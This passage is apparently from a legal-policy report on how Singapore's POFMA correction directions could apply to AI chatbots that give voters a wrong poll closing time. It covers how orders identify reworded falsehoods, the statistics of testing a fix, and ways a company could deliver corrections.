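| Chatbot quoting a page it has retrieved | The page, if the quotation is accurate | Targeted Correction Direction to the company; Correction Direction to the page's author | Whether the company "merely" provides access when its software chose the quotation |
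| AI summary above search results | The model, if the claim goes beyond the linked pages | Correction Direction to the search company for the summary | A summary that faithfully repeats a false page |
| Bot posting on a social network | Usually the bot | Correction Direction to the bot's operator; Targeted Correction Direction to the host platform | A user who induced the post |

The Act defines a search service in terms of an index of results, each linking to content stored elsewhere. The list of links on a Google page fits that definition, but a summary that answers the question does not fit it well. A company could instead call its summary a form of content aggregation, which is also among the Act's examples of intermediary services. That would be plausible if the summary repeated what the pages said, but much less so for the Munich overviews, which made accusations against the publishers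 that appeared on none of the pages.

Quotations need more care than the table suggests, because a company can be the speaker even when its chatbot repeats a source word for word. Suppose a chatbot finds an old page from the elections office and tells a voter that polls close at 6 p.m. If the page gives the hours for the previous election, when polls did close at six, the page is accurate. The chatbot made the mistake by applying those hours to this year's election, so the company would be the speaker. The chatbots that gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline may have made the same kind of mistake.

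The Munich judges pointed out that a reader can in principle check where a claim came from by comparing the answer with its sources. This is harder for an official who has only a screenshot. A chatbot may not show every page it used, and a link to a page doesn't prove that the answer came from it.

The 4,000 wrong answers might also have several causes. Suppose 2,500 came from the model's training, 1,000 from misreading the old page, and 500 from accurately quoting a local club that had published the wrong time. A Correction Direction to the company would fit the first 3,500. The other 500 would probably need a Targeted Correction Direction, plus a Correction Direction to the club. All 4,000 voters would have read the same false time, and only the company's records could show which order applied to which answer.

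## How an order can identify a falsehood that is worded differently each time

A correction order has to identify the falsehood precisely enough for the company to find it, whether the company is the speaker or an intermediary. Disobeying a direction is an offence under POFMA, so if the direction were vague, the company would not know what it must do to avoid prosecution. A minister who objects to a post can quote its text and give its address. But the chatbot's 4,000 wrong answers about polling hours are each worded differently, so quoting one does little to help the company recognise the rest.

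### What a direction must contain

Every correction or removal direction must identify the subject statement "in sufficient detail", according to the Act's text on Singapore Statutes Online. Directions to intermediaries and media companies must also identify the "subject material", meaning the post, article or other item containing the statement. Regulation 6 in Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Regulations 2019* (2019) also requires the online location of the statement or material and the basis for calling the statement false.

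The Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough, but it doesn't seem to require a quotation. In the SDP's case, the court accepted a subject statement that paraphrased the party's article. A minister could therefore use a plain proposition, such as "Polling stations in this election close at 6 p.m.", and apply it to thousands of differently worded answers.

Each answer still has to contain the proposition. The voter who finishes work at 6.30 read only that it would be too late by then. That implies that polls close by 6.30, but they could close at 6.15 rather than 6. A minister who had specified 6 p.m. might lose over that answer, much as the minister in the SDP's case lost over the meaning of "local".

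The online location is probably a smaller problem. The Act's definition covers websites, webpages, chatrooms, forums and anything else that a computer hosts and people can perceive through the internet, so a chat saved on the company's servers seems to qualify. A minister who doesn't know the address of any particular chat might name the chatbot's website, but the same website produced the 196,000 correct answers. The order would then have to rely on the subject statement alone to separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

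The subject material is harder to identify. For a chatbot, it is probably one answer given to one user, so a minister who wants to issue a Targeted Correction Direction would need a screenshot or the company's logs.

### Identical copies

POFMA uses two phrases for repeated falsehoods. The narrower one, "identical copies", applies to prescribed intermediaries. A Targeted Correction Direction can require them to notify users who open an identical copy of the subject material, and users they know have already opened one. This works well when several people upload the same video.

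An order covering identical copies would hardly ever work for a chatbot. It would apply to copies of the *material*, so two answers that both contain "Polls close at 6 p.m." are not identical if only one also lists the documents to bring. A minister could argue that the sentence alone is the material, since the Act defines material as anything that "consists of or contains" a statement. That reading would cover more answers, but not paraphrases.

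The extra duties might not apply to chatbots. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the prescribed services were Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, WeChat, Baidu and the Singapore forum HardwareZone. A minister might argue that Google Search includes the AI summaries above its results. Google could reply that the regulations prescribe Google Search only as an intermediary service, and that a summary Google composes is not one.

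### Substantially similar statements

Under section 11(3), a Correction Direction can require whoever communicated a falsehood to place a notice beside every copy of it, or of "a substantially similar statement", that they communicate in Singapore. A direction normally stays in force until someone cancels it or a court sets it aside, so the duty appears to cover answers that a chatbot has not yet written.

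Under the Act, an order can therefore extend to similar statements if the company is the speaker, but only to identical copies if it is an intermediary.

The Act does not define "substantially similar". Similarity of wording would be a poor test. If the false statement is "Polls close at 6 p.m.", the true statement "Polls close at 8 p.m." differs from it by only one character. An answer that reads "Some posts claim that polls close at 6 p.m., but this is wrong" contains the whole false statement and corrects it. A court would almost certainly have to compare meanings, and it would then need a way to decide how much the meaning can change.

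### The German core-content doctrine

German courts have more experience with this question. Under their *Kerntheorie*, or core-content doctrine, an injunction also covers variations that share whatever was characteristic of the original violation, so a publisher cannot avoid it just by changing a few words and repeating the claim. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed in a case about three photographs that this applies even when the order refers to only one specific example (BGH, 2014).

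A court order against a statement can also cover reworded versions of it. In OLG München's *Unzulässige identifizierende Verdachtsberichterstattung* (2024), a company had published nearly identical articles about a criminal suspect on two websites. The Munich Higher Regional Court explained that an injunction concerns a statement's content more than its exact wording, and covers a new version if the core of its meaning is unchanged. An injunction over one website would therefore also have covered the articles on the other. Injunctions work this way because a ban on identical wording alone would be much harder to enforce.

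The doctrine has limits. The core can include only what the court examined in the original case. The Munich judges also noted that the Federal Court of Justice had left open whether the doctrine, strictly speaking, applies to written reporting. Under BGH (2018), an injunction against a true statement that invades someone's privacy does not extend to versions that are less revealing and less intrusive. A wrong closing time is a different kind of case, but vaguer versions of it might also fall outside an order. For example, "Don't leave it too late to vote" gives less information than "Polls close at 6 p.m." and might just be sensible advice.

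The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews shows how a court can draft an order against a falsehood whose wording changes. The injunction lists the forbidden claims, eight about one publisher and seven about another, and reproduces the overviews that contained them. Google objected that the request was too vague because it did not specify the search terms or the underlying information. The court, LG München I, held that the examples identified the claims well enough and that the search terms were unnecessary. A minister could use the same format for a false claim about polling hours, stating the claim and including a few sample chatbot answers, without listing every question that might produce it.

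### The EU's equivalent-content test

The CJEU's judgment in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) sets a narrower limit. In April 2016, a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens and added an insulting and defamatory comment about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the party's parliamentary group. Facebook did not remove the comment when she asked. A Vienna court then ordered Facebook to stop publishing her photograph with the same allegations or with words of equivalent meaning. An appeal court limited the ban on equivalent wording to posts that someone had brought to Facebook's attention.

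Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether such an order was compatible with EU law, which bars countries from making hosts monitor everything they store. The judges allowed it for identical content, whoever posts it. They also allowed it for equivalent content, because otherwise people could evade an order by posting barely altered versions, and the victim would have to keep going back to court. But they attached conditions:

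- the message must remain essentially unchanged;
- the order must specify the elements to look for, such as the person's name and the circumstances of the violation;
- the differences in wording must not require the host to make an "independent assessment" of the content.

The judges assumed that Facebook would find equivalent posts with automated search tools. In 2019, those tools mostly matched names, phrases and images. A language model can now compare meanings, including across languages, and it isn't clear whether this comparison would count as an independent assessment or as automated searching.

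The conditions protect hosts from having to monitor other people's content. A company has a weaker claim to that protection when it is the speaker, and the Munich court refused to treat Google as a host for its overviews. The last condition still makes sense for any order, because a company should not have to guess how a court would judge each new sentence.

European courts are still deciding how far a host's duty extends. Renate Künast, a Green politician in Germany, sued Meta over a meme that paired her photograph with an invented quotation about Germans learning Turkish. Meta removed the meme after she reported it but refused to prevent similar content from spreading, according to a note by the law firm Loschelder (2026). The order in LG Frankfurt (2023) bans both identical memes and those with the same core, but only those that exist when the judgment becomes final. That limit makes sense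 for stored posts, but an order restricted in this way would achieve little against a chatbot, which writes each new answer only when someone asks. The case had reached the EU Court of Justice by late October 2026 (Brenneke 2026, *Löschung von Falschzitaten*; Nicolaus 2026, *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*).

### Five versions of the same error

The table applies these tests to five answers a voter might receive. The entries are predictions for an order that quotes "Polls close at 6 p.m." and specifies the election.

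| What the voter reads | Identical copy | Substantially similar | Equivalent content (EU) | Same core (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Polls close at 6 p.m." | Yes, if the rest of the answer matches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You have until six this evening, so try to go before dinner." | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| "Tempat mengundi ditutup pada pukul 6 petang." (Malay for the first version) | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
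| "Polls open at 8 a.m. and stay open for ten hours." | No | Probably | Uncertain | Probably |
| Half past six will be too late, so a postal vote would have been better | No | Uncertain | Probably not | Uncertain |

The translation has the same meaning as the original but shares almost no words with it. The EU ruling refers to content "worded slightly differently", and a strict reader might not apply that phrase to another language. But the ruling's reasoning is about the message, and checking a translated closing time takes no judgement. Checking the ten-hour version takes simple arithmetic, which is arguably still mechanical.

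The last version is the hardest because it gives no closing time and is misleading only in combination with the voter's plans. The Munich judges, ruling on implied claims about the publishers, held that a court can ban an implied claim only if it is a claim of fact and readers would find the conclusion compelling. Otherwise speakers would have to anticipate and reject every inference that someone might draw. A voter would very likely find the conclusion that the polls close by half past six compelling, but the claim in the order is slightly different.

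A minister could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a weaker subject statement, such as "Polling stations in this election close before 8 p.m." All five versions imply this, as does any claim that polls close at 6 p.m. The statement would also cover a chatbot that starts saying 7 p.m., which an order about 6 p.m. might miss. It should still satisfy the Court of Appeal's requirement that the recipient know which claim to answer. The order would need to name the election and refer to polling stations, so that it doesn't cover a correct answer about the previous election's hours or the deadline for postal ballots.

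An order can identify the falsehood this way only because the truth is a single number. If a chatbot gave a slanted account of a minister's conduct, there might be no simple proposition that covers every version, and a broad one could also cover fair criticism.

### How many questions it takes to find the error

Even a well-drafted order depends on someone noticing the error. If voters ask 200,000 questions and each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is 4,000.

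An official who asks *n* independent questions gets only correct answers with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.02, the result is 148.3, so the official needs 149 questions. Asking one a minute would take about two and a half hours, and software could ask them much faster. For an error rate of 0.1%, which would still mislead 200 voters, the official would need 2,995 questions.

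### How to check that a fix has worked

Suppose the company changes its system and then asks the chatbot 3,000 test questions without seeing an error. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance of a clean result would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. A clean result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.1%. The general formula for this upper limit is:

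1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

A rate just below 0.1% would still produce almost 200 wrong answers to 200,000 questions. That would be a big improvement on 4,000, but not proof that the error has gone. The company would need about 60,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to 10 wrong answers, and about 600,000, three times the number of questions the voters asked, to bring it below one.

It would also be a mistake for an order to require a test with no errors. A company that cut its error rate from 2% to 0.05%, a fortyfold improvement, would still have a 78% chance of seeing at least one error in 3,000 tests. A single error in 3,000 tests puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.16%, or 316 wrong answers. An order that sets a maximum error rate and a number of tests would be fairer than one that forbids the chatbot from ever repeating the claim, because no company could show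 that it had complied with a total ban.

### Why clean tests can be misleading

These formulas assume that the test questions are independent and resemble what voters ask. Both assumptions are doubtful for a chatbot whose answers depend on the user.

Suppose all 4,000 errors go to voters who mention one particular district. These voters make up 10% of users, and the chatbot gives them the wrong time in a fifth of its answers. The overall error rate is still 2%. But if only 1% of an official's test questions mention the district, the chance of finding the error in 149 questions falls from 95% to 26%. If no test questions mention the district, the chance is zero, however many the official asks.

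Repeating the same question is also less informative than it looks. It measures how much the answers vary by chance, but not how they vary with the wording. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of times the tester repeats each wording, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the results for one wording are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different wordings) to 1 (identical). If the company tests 60 wordings 50 times each and *ρ* is 0.1, its 3,000 questions provide only as much information as about 508 independent ones. If the test finds no wrong answers, the upper limit then rises to roughly 0.6%, or about 1,200 wrong answers. The 0.1 is an assumption, and the real *ρ* could be much higher if some wordings nearly always produce wrong answers.

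The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election study suggests that wording and language affect chatbots' answers. The models made more errors in Spanish than in English, so a company that tested its fix only in English could miss many of the errors. The Utah answers also depended on how directly the researchers asked the question.

The researchers asked each model each question only once per language, so they couldn't tell whether a different answer to any single question came from the wording or from chance. Separating the two would require asking each version many times. Measuring the effect of a user's profile would also require repeating the questions from accounts with different histories.

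The best test questions would be a random sample of those voters really asked, with their languages, locations and earlier messages included. This would give each group its proper weight, so finding no errors in 3,000 questions would again support a limit of about 0.1% for voters as a whole. The limit for a small group would be much looser. If only 30 of the 3,000 questions were in Tamil, finding no errors would still allow an error rate of nearly 10% for Tamil speakers. Only the company has these conversations, and using them for tests raises privacy concerns.

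A clean test result also goes out of date. Google's overview about the German publisher changed within six days and gained a new accusation, so a test on Monday may not reflect the answers people get from a chatbot on polling day. The company would have to run the tests again if it updated the model or if the search system found a different page.

Someone also has to grade the answers. A program that searches for "6 p.m." would miss the advice to the voter who finishes work at half past six. If the grader catches only 80% of wrong answers, 3,000 clean tests count as only 2,400, and the limit rises from about 200 wrong answers to 250. That assumes the grader misses errors at random. A grader that always misses one type of wrong answer could report no errors while the chatbot kept giving that answer to voters.

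## How a company could deliver a correction through a chatbot

A company that learns its chatbot has been giving voters the wrong closing time has three tasks: telling the 4,000 people who have already read "6 p.m.", attaching a notice if the chatbot repeats the mistake, and trying to stop the mistake from recurring. A social network can do much of the first two by putting one notice on the post. A chatbot company needs different software for each task, and some of that software works much better than the rest.

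POFMA also separates these tasks. Under the Act's text on Singapore Statutes Online, a Correction Direction can require a notice to "a specified person or description of persons", which could mean everyone who asked about polling hours that week. It can also require a notice beside later copies of the falsehood, but it can't require the company to stop making the mistake. For that, a minister would need one of the two removal directions, neither of which had been used by July 2026.

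### Finding the voters who read the wrong time

If a chatbot gives 4,000 users a false answer, fixing the chatbot does not tell those users that the answer was wrong. Singapore's health ministry faced a similar problem early in the coronavirus outbreak, when the politician Lim Tean and a Facebook page shared a false report and then removed it. Marketing-Interactive reports that the ministry still required notices on their pages, so that people who had seen the posts would learn the facts.

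To find the 4,000, the company would have to search its stored conversations by meaning, because the wrong answers share no fixed wording. It could first discard conversations from other countries and weeks, then pick out those that might be about voting, using keywords and "embeddings" (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings). Finally, a language model could read each remaining conversation and judge whether the answer implies that polling stations close before 8 p.m.

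Suppose this last step catches 95% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 1% of the right ones. It would find 3,800 of the 4,000 misinformed voters and miss 200. It would also flag 1,960 of the 196,000 correct answers, so about a third of the 5,760 notices would go to people who already had the right time.

The earlier steps matter because most conversations have nothing to do with voting. If the service handled 20 million conversations that week and the company checked all of them, wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the unrelated ones would add 19,800 notices.

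The harm done by a mistaken notice depends on its wording. "You were given the wrong closing time" would be false for the 1,960 voters who were given the right one. "Polling stations close at 8 p.m." is true for everyone, and at worst it tells some people what they already know. POFMA allows the second wording, because a correction notice can state the correct fact without stating that something was false.

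With a notice like that, the company could message all 200,000 people who asked about polling hours and skip the hardest step, which is telling wrong answers from right ones. It would miss only voters whose questions it failed to recognise as about polling hours. This works because the correct fact is short and useful to everyone who asked. But a message to 200,000 people about a minister's conduct would spread the original accusation to many who had never read it.

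The notice also has to reach voters before the polls close. Few would see a banner inside the old chat by then, so the company would need to use email or a phone notification. The company should also correct any stored memory that contains the error, such as a note that the user plans to vote before six, because the chatbot might otherwise use it in a later answer.

### Voters the company can't reach

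Some of the 4,000 will have left no conversation to search, or no address for a notice. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that between April and June 2024, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without signing in and added a temporary chat mode. A company might hold the text of a signed-out conversation but have no way to contact the person. It may also have erased temporary chats and chats that users deleted.

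Business accounts raise a different problem, because an employer may pay for access on condition that the chatbot company doesn't read or keep its staff's conversations. If the company has kept them anyway, POFMA doesn't allow it to use that contract, or any other legal duty, as a defence to a charge of ignoring a direction. The Act also protects a company from civil and criminal liability for what it does with reasonable care and in good faith to comply. But that protection might not help much in a foreign court applying its own privacy law, and the company can't retrieve conversations it never stored, even if ordered to.

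Suppose 600 of the 4,000 voters who read the wrong time were signed out, 300 used a temporary chat or deleted the conversation, and 700 used business accounts that keep no records. The company could then contact at most 2,400. A search that catches 95% of wrong answers would find 2,280 of those voters, or 57% of the original 4,000.

Privacy is also a reason for caution where a search is possible. The company would read private conversations to find out who had asked about voting, and some of them would reveal how people planned to vote. It could reduce the intrusion by having software do the matching, deleting the list once the notices had gone out, and telling the government only how many it had sent, since POFMA's correction powers require a notice but not a list of names.

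It isn't clear that the Act would require a search if the company were an intermediary. The duty to notify earlier users covers only those whom the company "knows" had accessed the material. A chatbot company that has not searched its conversations could say that it doesn't know who received the wrong time, and the Act has no rule on whether it must find out.

### The exemption for search engines

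On 30 September 2019, two days before POFMA took effect, Singapore's communications ministry exempted Google Search and Baidu from three duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*. Under a Targeted Correction Direction, they would not have to notify people who had already seen the material or show notices to people who opened identical copies. Under a Disabling Direction, they would not have to disable identical copies.

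The reason is probably technical. Asia News Network's *Singapore's fake news law to come into effect Oct 2* (2019) reports that some companies received exemptions to give them time to build what the law required, though it doesn't link this reason to the search engines' order. Delivering a correction is harder for a search engine than for a social network because the pages belong to other people, copies can be anywhere on the web, and many people search without an account.

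The government quickly lifted a separate set of exemptions, which had freed several platforms from General Correction Directions. *Lifting of Temporary Exemptions from General Correction Directions* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2020) announced that these exemptions would end on 31 January 2020 because of the coronavirus. Google Search and Baidu were among the services that then had to carry correction notices. Malay Mail (2020) reports that the exemptions had been meant to leave time for "necessary arrangements and technological measures". The announcement concerned a different duty, so it doesn't show that the search engines must now notify earlier readers.

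The main list of prescribed services has since grown. As amended up to April 2024, the regulations on Singapore Statutes Online (2019) list Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, X, HardwareZone, Baidu, TikTok and LinkedIn, but do not name any chatbot. If the 2019 exemption still applies, Google would not have to notify voters who had already read one of its AI summaries, even if the Google Search entry covers those summaries.

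The exemption is still a useful precedent for chatbots. It shows that the government can excuse a type of service from notifying earlier users but require it to show a notice to everyone from then on. Showing a notice to later users is much easier to build than notifying earlier ones.

### Adding a notice to new answers

Attaching a notice to posts is simple. According to Malay Mail, the transport minister sent Facebook a Targeted Correction Direction in January 2020 over two users' posts that falsely claimed Woodlands train station had closed for disinfection. This was a plain, practical error, like a wrong poll closing time, and Facebook had to label only two posts.

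A chatbot company would need an output filter, software that checks each answer before or while the user sees it. The filter would compare the meaning of the answer with the subject statement and, if they matched, add the notice, block the answer or have the model write another. Many chatbots display an answer word by word as the model produces it, so the company would have to either briefly hold back answers about voting or add the notice after the voter has read "6 p.m."

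A filter makes the same two kinds of error as the search of old conversations. If another 200,000 voters asked and the chatbot still gave 2% of them the wrong time, a filter that caught 95% of wrong answers would let 200 of the 4,000 through without a notice.

The company could lower that number by adding the official closing time to every answer about voting hours. The filter would then only have to recognise the subject, which is easier than recognising an error. It would still miss some answers, such as the one telling a voter that half past six will be too late, if most of the conversation was about the voter's job. If the answer gives 6 p.m. and the notice underneath gives 8 p.m., the voter also has to decide which to believe. Replacing the answer would be clearer, though POFMA's correction powers don't require it.

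When the recipient is an intermediary, the Act requires a visible notice to be conspicuous on any device, near the false statement where that is relevant, and readable without following a link. A small "i" that opens a separate page would not be enough. An audio notice must be loud and slow enough to understand, so a chatbot that answers aloud would probably have to speak the correction too. If the notice is hard to see, the minister can order changes.

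### Giving the model the right time

The company can also try to prevent the wrong answer. The quickest way is to add a verified sentence, such as "Polling stations in this election close at 8 p.m.", to the instructions given to the model at the start of every conversation. This takes minutes, can be limited to users in one country, and is easy to remove after the election. But the model generates words by probability, so the instruction makes "8 p.m." more likely without ruling out "6 p.m." It may have less effect in a long chat where the model has already written "6 p.m.", because that mistake remains part of its input. Each correction also makes the instructions longer, so this method suits a few urgent facts better than thousands of orders.

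A more lasting approach is to have the chatbot search an official source whenever someone asks about voting. The company can add the election office's page or data to the material the chatbot searches and rank it above other sources. OpenAI's arrangement to use Democracy Works' data in ChatGPT is similar. This approach fails when the software doesn't detect that a question needs a search, or when the model misreads the results.

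Sometimes the mistake comes from a web page. If the local club that published the wrong time corrects its page, the 500 errors that came from it should stop once the chatbot's search system has read the new version. The correction also helps other chatbots that use the page. The company can't edit the club's site, but it can stop using the page immediately. The old official page that the chatbot misread in another 1,000 answers needs only a clear date. Changing these pages won't fix the 2,500 errors that came from training.

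These methods work better together. If the verified text reduced the error rate from 2% to 0.1%, the next 200,000 answers would contain 200 errors. A filter that caught 95% of those would leave 10. This assumes that the two methods fail independently, which is optimistic because an unusual question could defeat both. Confirming an error rate that low would take about 60,000 test answers without an error.

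### The complaints against OpenAI

People have already asked OpenAI to correct individual facts under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation lets anyone ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them, and it requires organisations to take every reasonable step to keep such data accurate. It doesn't cover polling hours, which are not personal data, but OpenAI's responses to these requests show what it thought it could do to correct a fact.

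In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (noyb, 2024) reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. OpenAI could block the date from answers to prompts about that person only by blocking everything else about the person too. A similar block on incorrect polling hours would stop a chatbot from discussing the election at all.

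The second complaint was about a much worse mistake. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), none of this was true, although the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. OpenAI sent a standard reply. noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and "fine-tune" the model (train it further on selected examples) so that it produced accurate information about Holmen.

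By then ChatGPT had started searching the web when someone asked about a person, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this wasn't enough, because the false information might still be in the model. The complaint also notes that the original conversation still existed. Web search had largely accomplished the third task for Holmen but did nothing toward the first, though Holmen was the only known reader of the false answer.

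The law's purpose determines whether hidden traces in the model matter. noyb's argument is plausible under the GDPR, which also applies to data that a company holds internally. POFMA deals with statements that reach users, so it would not be a problem if the model could produce a wrong closing time but never did.

noyb's case records show no decision on either complaint. The authorities passed both to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which handles many cases against technology companies with European headquarters there. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the first as pending in late 2025, and noyb listed the second as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it. A group of European regulators addressed the general issue in 2024. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports their view that OpenAI's warnings to users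 helped prevent misunderstandings but did not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

Four Canadian regulators reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete their information (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. If OpenAI couldn't correct an error about someone, it put that person's verified details on a "blocklist" to keep them out of answers. The regulators called this pragmatic but noted that it failed when OpenAI couldn't confirm whom the information was about.

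OpenAI told the Canadian regulators about two newer methods. It can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest, which it had said it could not do in the 2024 case. It can also prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. Neither method changes the model's internal numbers. Both would be easier to use for polling hours than for facts about people, because polling hours have one official answer and the company would not have to verify anyone's identity.

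### Changing the model itself

Model editing means changing a trained model's internal numbers so that it states a particular fact differently. ROME, a method that researchers published in 2022, shows the basic idea. It treats one layer of the model as a table of numbers, *W*, that turns a pattern representing a subject, *k*, into a pattern representing what the model recalls about that subject, *v*. ROME first works out a new pattern, *v*₂, that would make the model state the new fact. It then makes a small change to the table so that:

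*W*₂*k* = *v*₂

The method makes the change that least affects the results for other subjects. In a well-known demonstration, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later methods can edit many facts at once.

Researchers usually test whether an edit still works when the question is reworded and whether it leaves related facts unchanged. Polling hours would be hard on both tests. The edit would have to work in Malay, and for a voter who asks whether half past six is too late. But it must not change the previous election's closing time, which was 6 p.m., or the 5 p.m. deadline for postal ballots. If the hours change at the next election, the company also has to edit the model again, whereas if it had put the correction in the chatbot's instructions, it could delete the sentence.

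"Unlearning" methods train a model to stop producing certain information. They suit private data better than wrong answers, because a voter who no longer sees the wrong time, 6 p.m., still needs the right one, 8 p.m. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model to remove specific personal information was "not currently feasible". It said that training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers and leaves no stored copy of a fact to delete. This suggests that a court shouldn't assume a company has a reliable method ready for use. But OpenAI was describing older models, and the claim helped its case in the investigation, so it doesn't show that nobody can edit a current model.

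Retraining the whole model on corrected data is the slowest option. noyb argues that, as far as is currently known, only retraining would let Holmen be sure the false story was gone. Even that might not be enough, because ChatGPT seems to have invented the story, and removing texts from the training data can't prevent a mistake that none of them contained. A model could similarly produce "6 p.m." from the hours of other elections.

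Finding the relevant training text would also be difficult. In a separate case about a Dutch request for access to personal data, OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports that the company could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every passage about a person. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training. A company could search its data for "polls close at 6 p.m.", but most of the results would probably be true statements about other elections.

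Changes to a model can also disappear when the company replaces it. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not build its current models on them, so it would have had to repeat any edit in the new ones. An instruction or a filter can carry over to the next model, though the company should test it again.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for others to download and run. These developers have no record of the resulting conversations to search, and they cannot control the instructions or filters that other people use.

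| Method | Chatbot the company runs | Copy that someone else runs |
|---|---|---|
| Message to earlier users | Works for signed-in users with stored chats | The developer can't do it; the deployer may be able to |
| Output filter or notice | Works, with some misses | Only the deployer can add it |
| Verified text in instructions or search results | Works in most conversations | Only the deployer can add it |
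| Correction of a source page | Helps if the page caused the error | Helps if the copy searches the web |
| Editing or retraining | Slow or uncertain | The developer can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |

When a chatbot runs on a downloaded model, the practical recipient of a correction order is the deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to users. For example, a newspaper that runs such a chatbot on its website could add the official poll closing time the same afternoon. If voters run the model on their own computers, there is no deployer to order, and POFMA probably doesn't cover the answers anyway.

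The same division applies when a deployer rents access to a model that a developer runs. The deployer can usually write the instructions, add a filter and keep its own records, but it can't edit the model. Only the developer could comply with an order to change the model's internal numbers.

### When compliance is "not technically possible"

A company that can't carry out a direction can appeal on the ground that "it is not technically possible to comply", or, if it is later prosecuted, defend itself by showing a reasonable excuse. The grounds of appeal don't mention cost, so a method that works but is very expensive seems to count as technically possible.

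At the second stage, if a company faces prosecution for ignoring a Targeted, General or Disabling Direction, the court must consider the state of the art and the cost of complying relative to the company's means. A reasonable excuse is also a defence for ignoring a Correction or Stop Communication Direction, but the Act doesn't specify what the court must consider. The court could still consider the same factors. On the wording alone, though, a company that counts as the speaker has less protection than one that counts as an intermediary, even if both use the same software.

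The procedure for challenging a direction is quick by legal standards. The regulations on Singapore Statutes Online give the minister two working days to decide on a request to change or cancel a direction, and no reply by then counts as a refusal. Asia News Network reports that the High Court could hear an appeal as early as nine days after the first request, for a filing fee of S$200. Nine days is still too long in the last week of a campaign, so the court's power to suspend a direction on technical grounds matters more. Asking the minister for a change may be more realistic, since ministers have granted such requests before.

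In the polling-hours example, an appeal against an order to show a notice from now on should fail, because the company can use ordinary software to put the official time under every answer about voting hours. The company has a better argument if the order requires a notice beside "every copy" of any substantially similar statement, because no filter will recognise them all. A court might avoid this problem by reading the order as requiring only what the best available filter can do, but the Act doesn't say that. The minister could avoid it more reliably by ordering a notice on all answers about polling hours.

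The company could partly comply with an order to notify earlier readers, because it can message signed-in users whose conversations it has kept. It could fairly object to an order covering all 4,000 readers, because it has no way to reach those who were signed out. It would have few grounds to appeal an order limited to users it can identify and contact.

The third task comes closest to being technically impossible. A Stop Communication Direction requires the company to take the steps needed to "ensure" that the statement is no longer available to users in Singapore. A company can reduce the error to a few answers in 200,000, but it can't promise that the model will never produce another. The government could reply that the company can easily switch the chatbot off in Singapore until the polls close. If the court accepted that, almost no chatbot company could win an appeal on the ground of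 technical impossibility. It seems more sensible to treat compliance as possible only if the company can keep the service running, but no court has yet decided this for a chatbot.

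## Whether correction notices change what people believe

A correction only helps a misinformed voter who sees it, believes it, remembers it until polling day and then votes. Researchers usually measure one or two of these outcomes, and a notice that succeeds at one can fail at another. Most experiments show participants the correction directly, so the results are much better evidence about whether people believe corrections than about whether they would notice them.

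### Labels on social media posts

The best evidence on belief concerns fact-checkers' warning labels. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) describes 21 online experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT ran with 14,133 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of headlines or said how likely they were to share them, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in those headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%, relative to people who saw no warnings.

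People don't always share what they say they would. On X, users write corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post once people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,757 posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than they would otherwise have been, but views were only 13.5% lower.

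Notes reduced reposts by only 11.6% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. The fastest quarter of notes, which appeared within about 12 hours, reduced reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours reduced them by 0.1%.

Warnings on some false posts may also lead people to assume that someone has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, first tested this with 5,271 people, using a small "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. When no headlines were tagged, participants rated the accuracy of false headlines at 0.220 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the tags, the average fell to 0.187 for tagged headlines but rose to 0.229 for untagged false ones.

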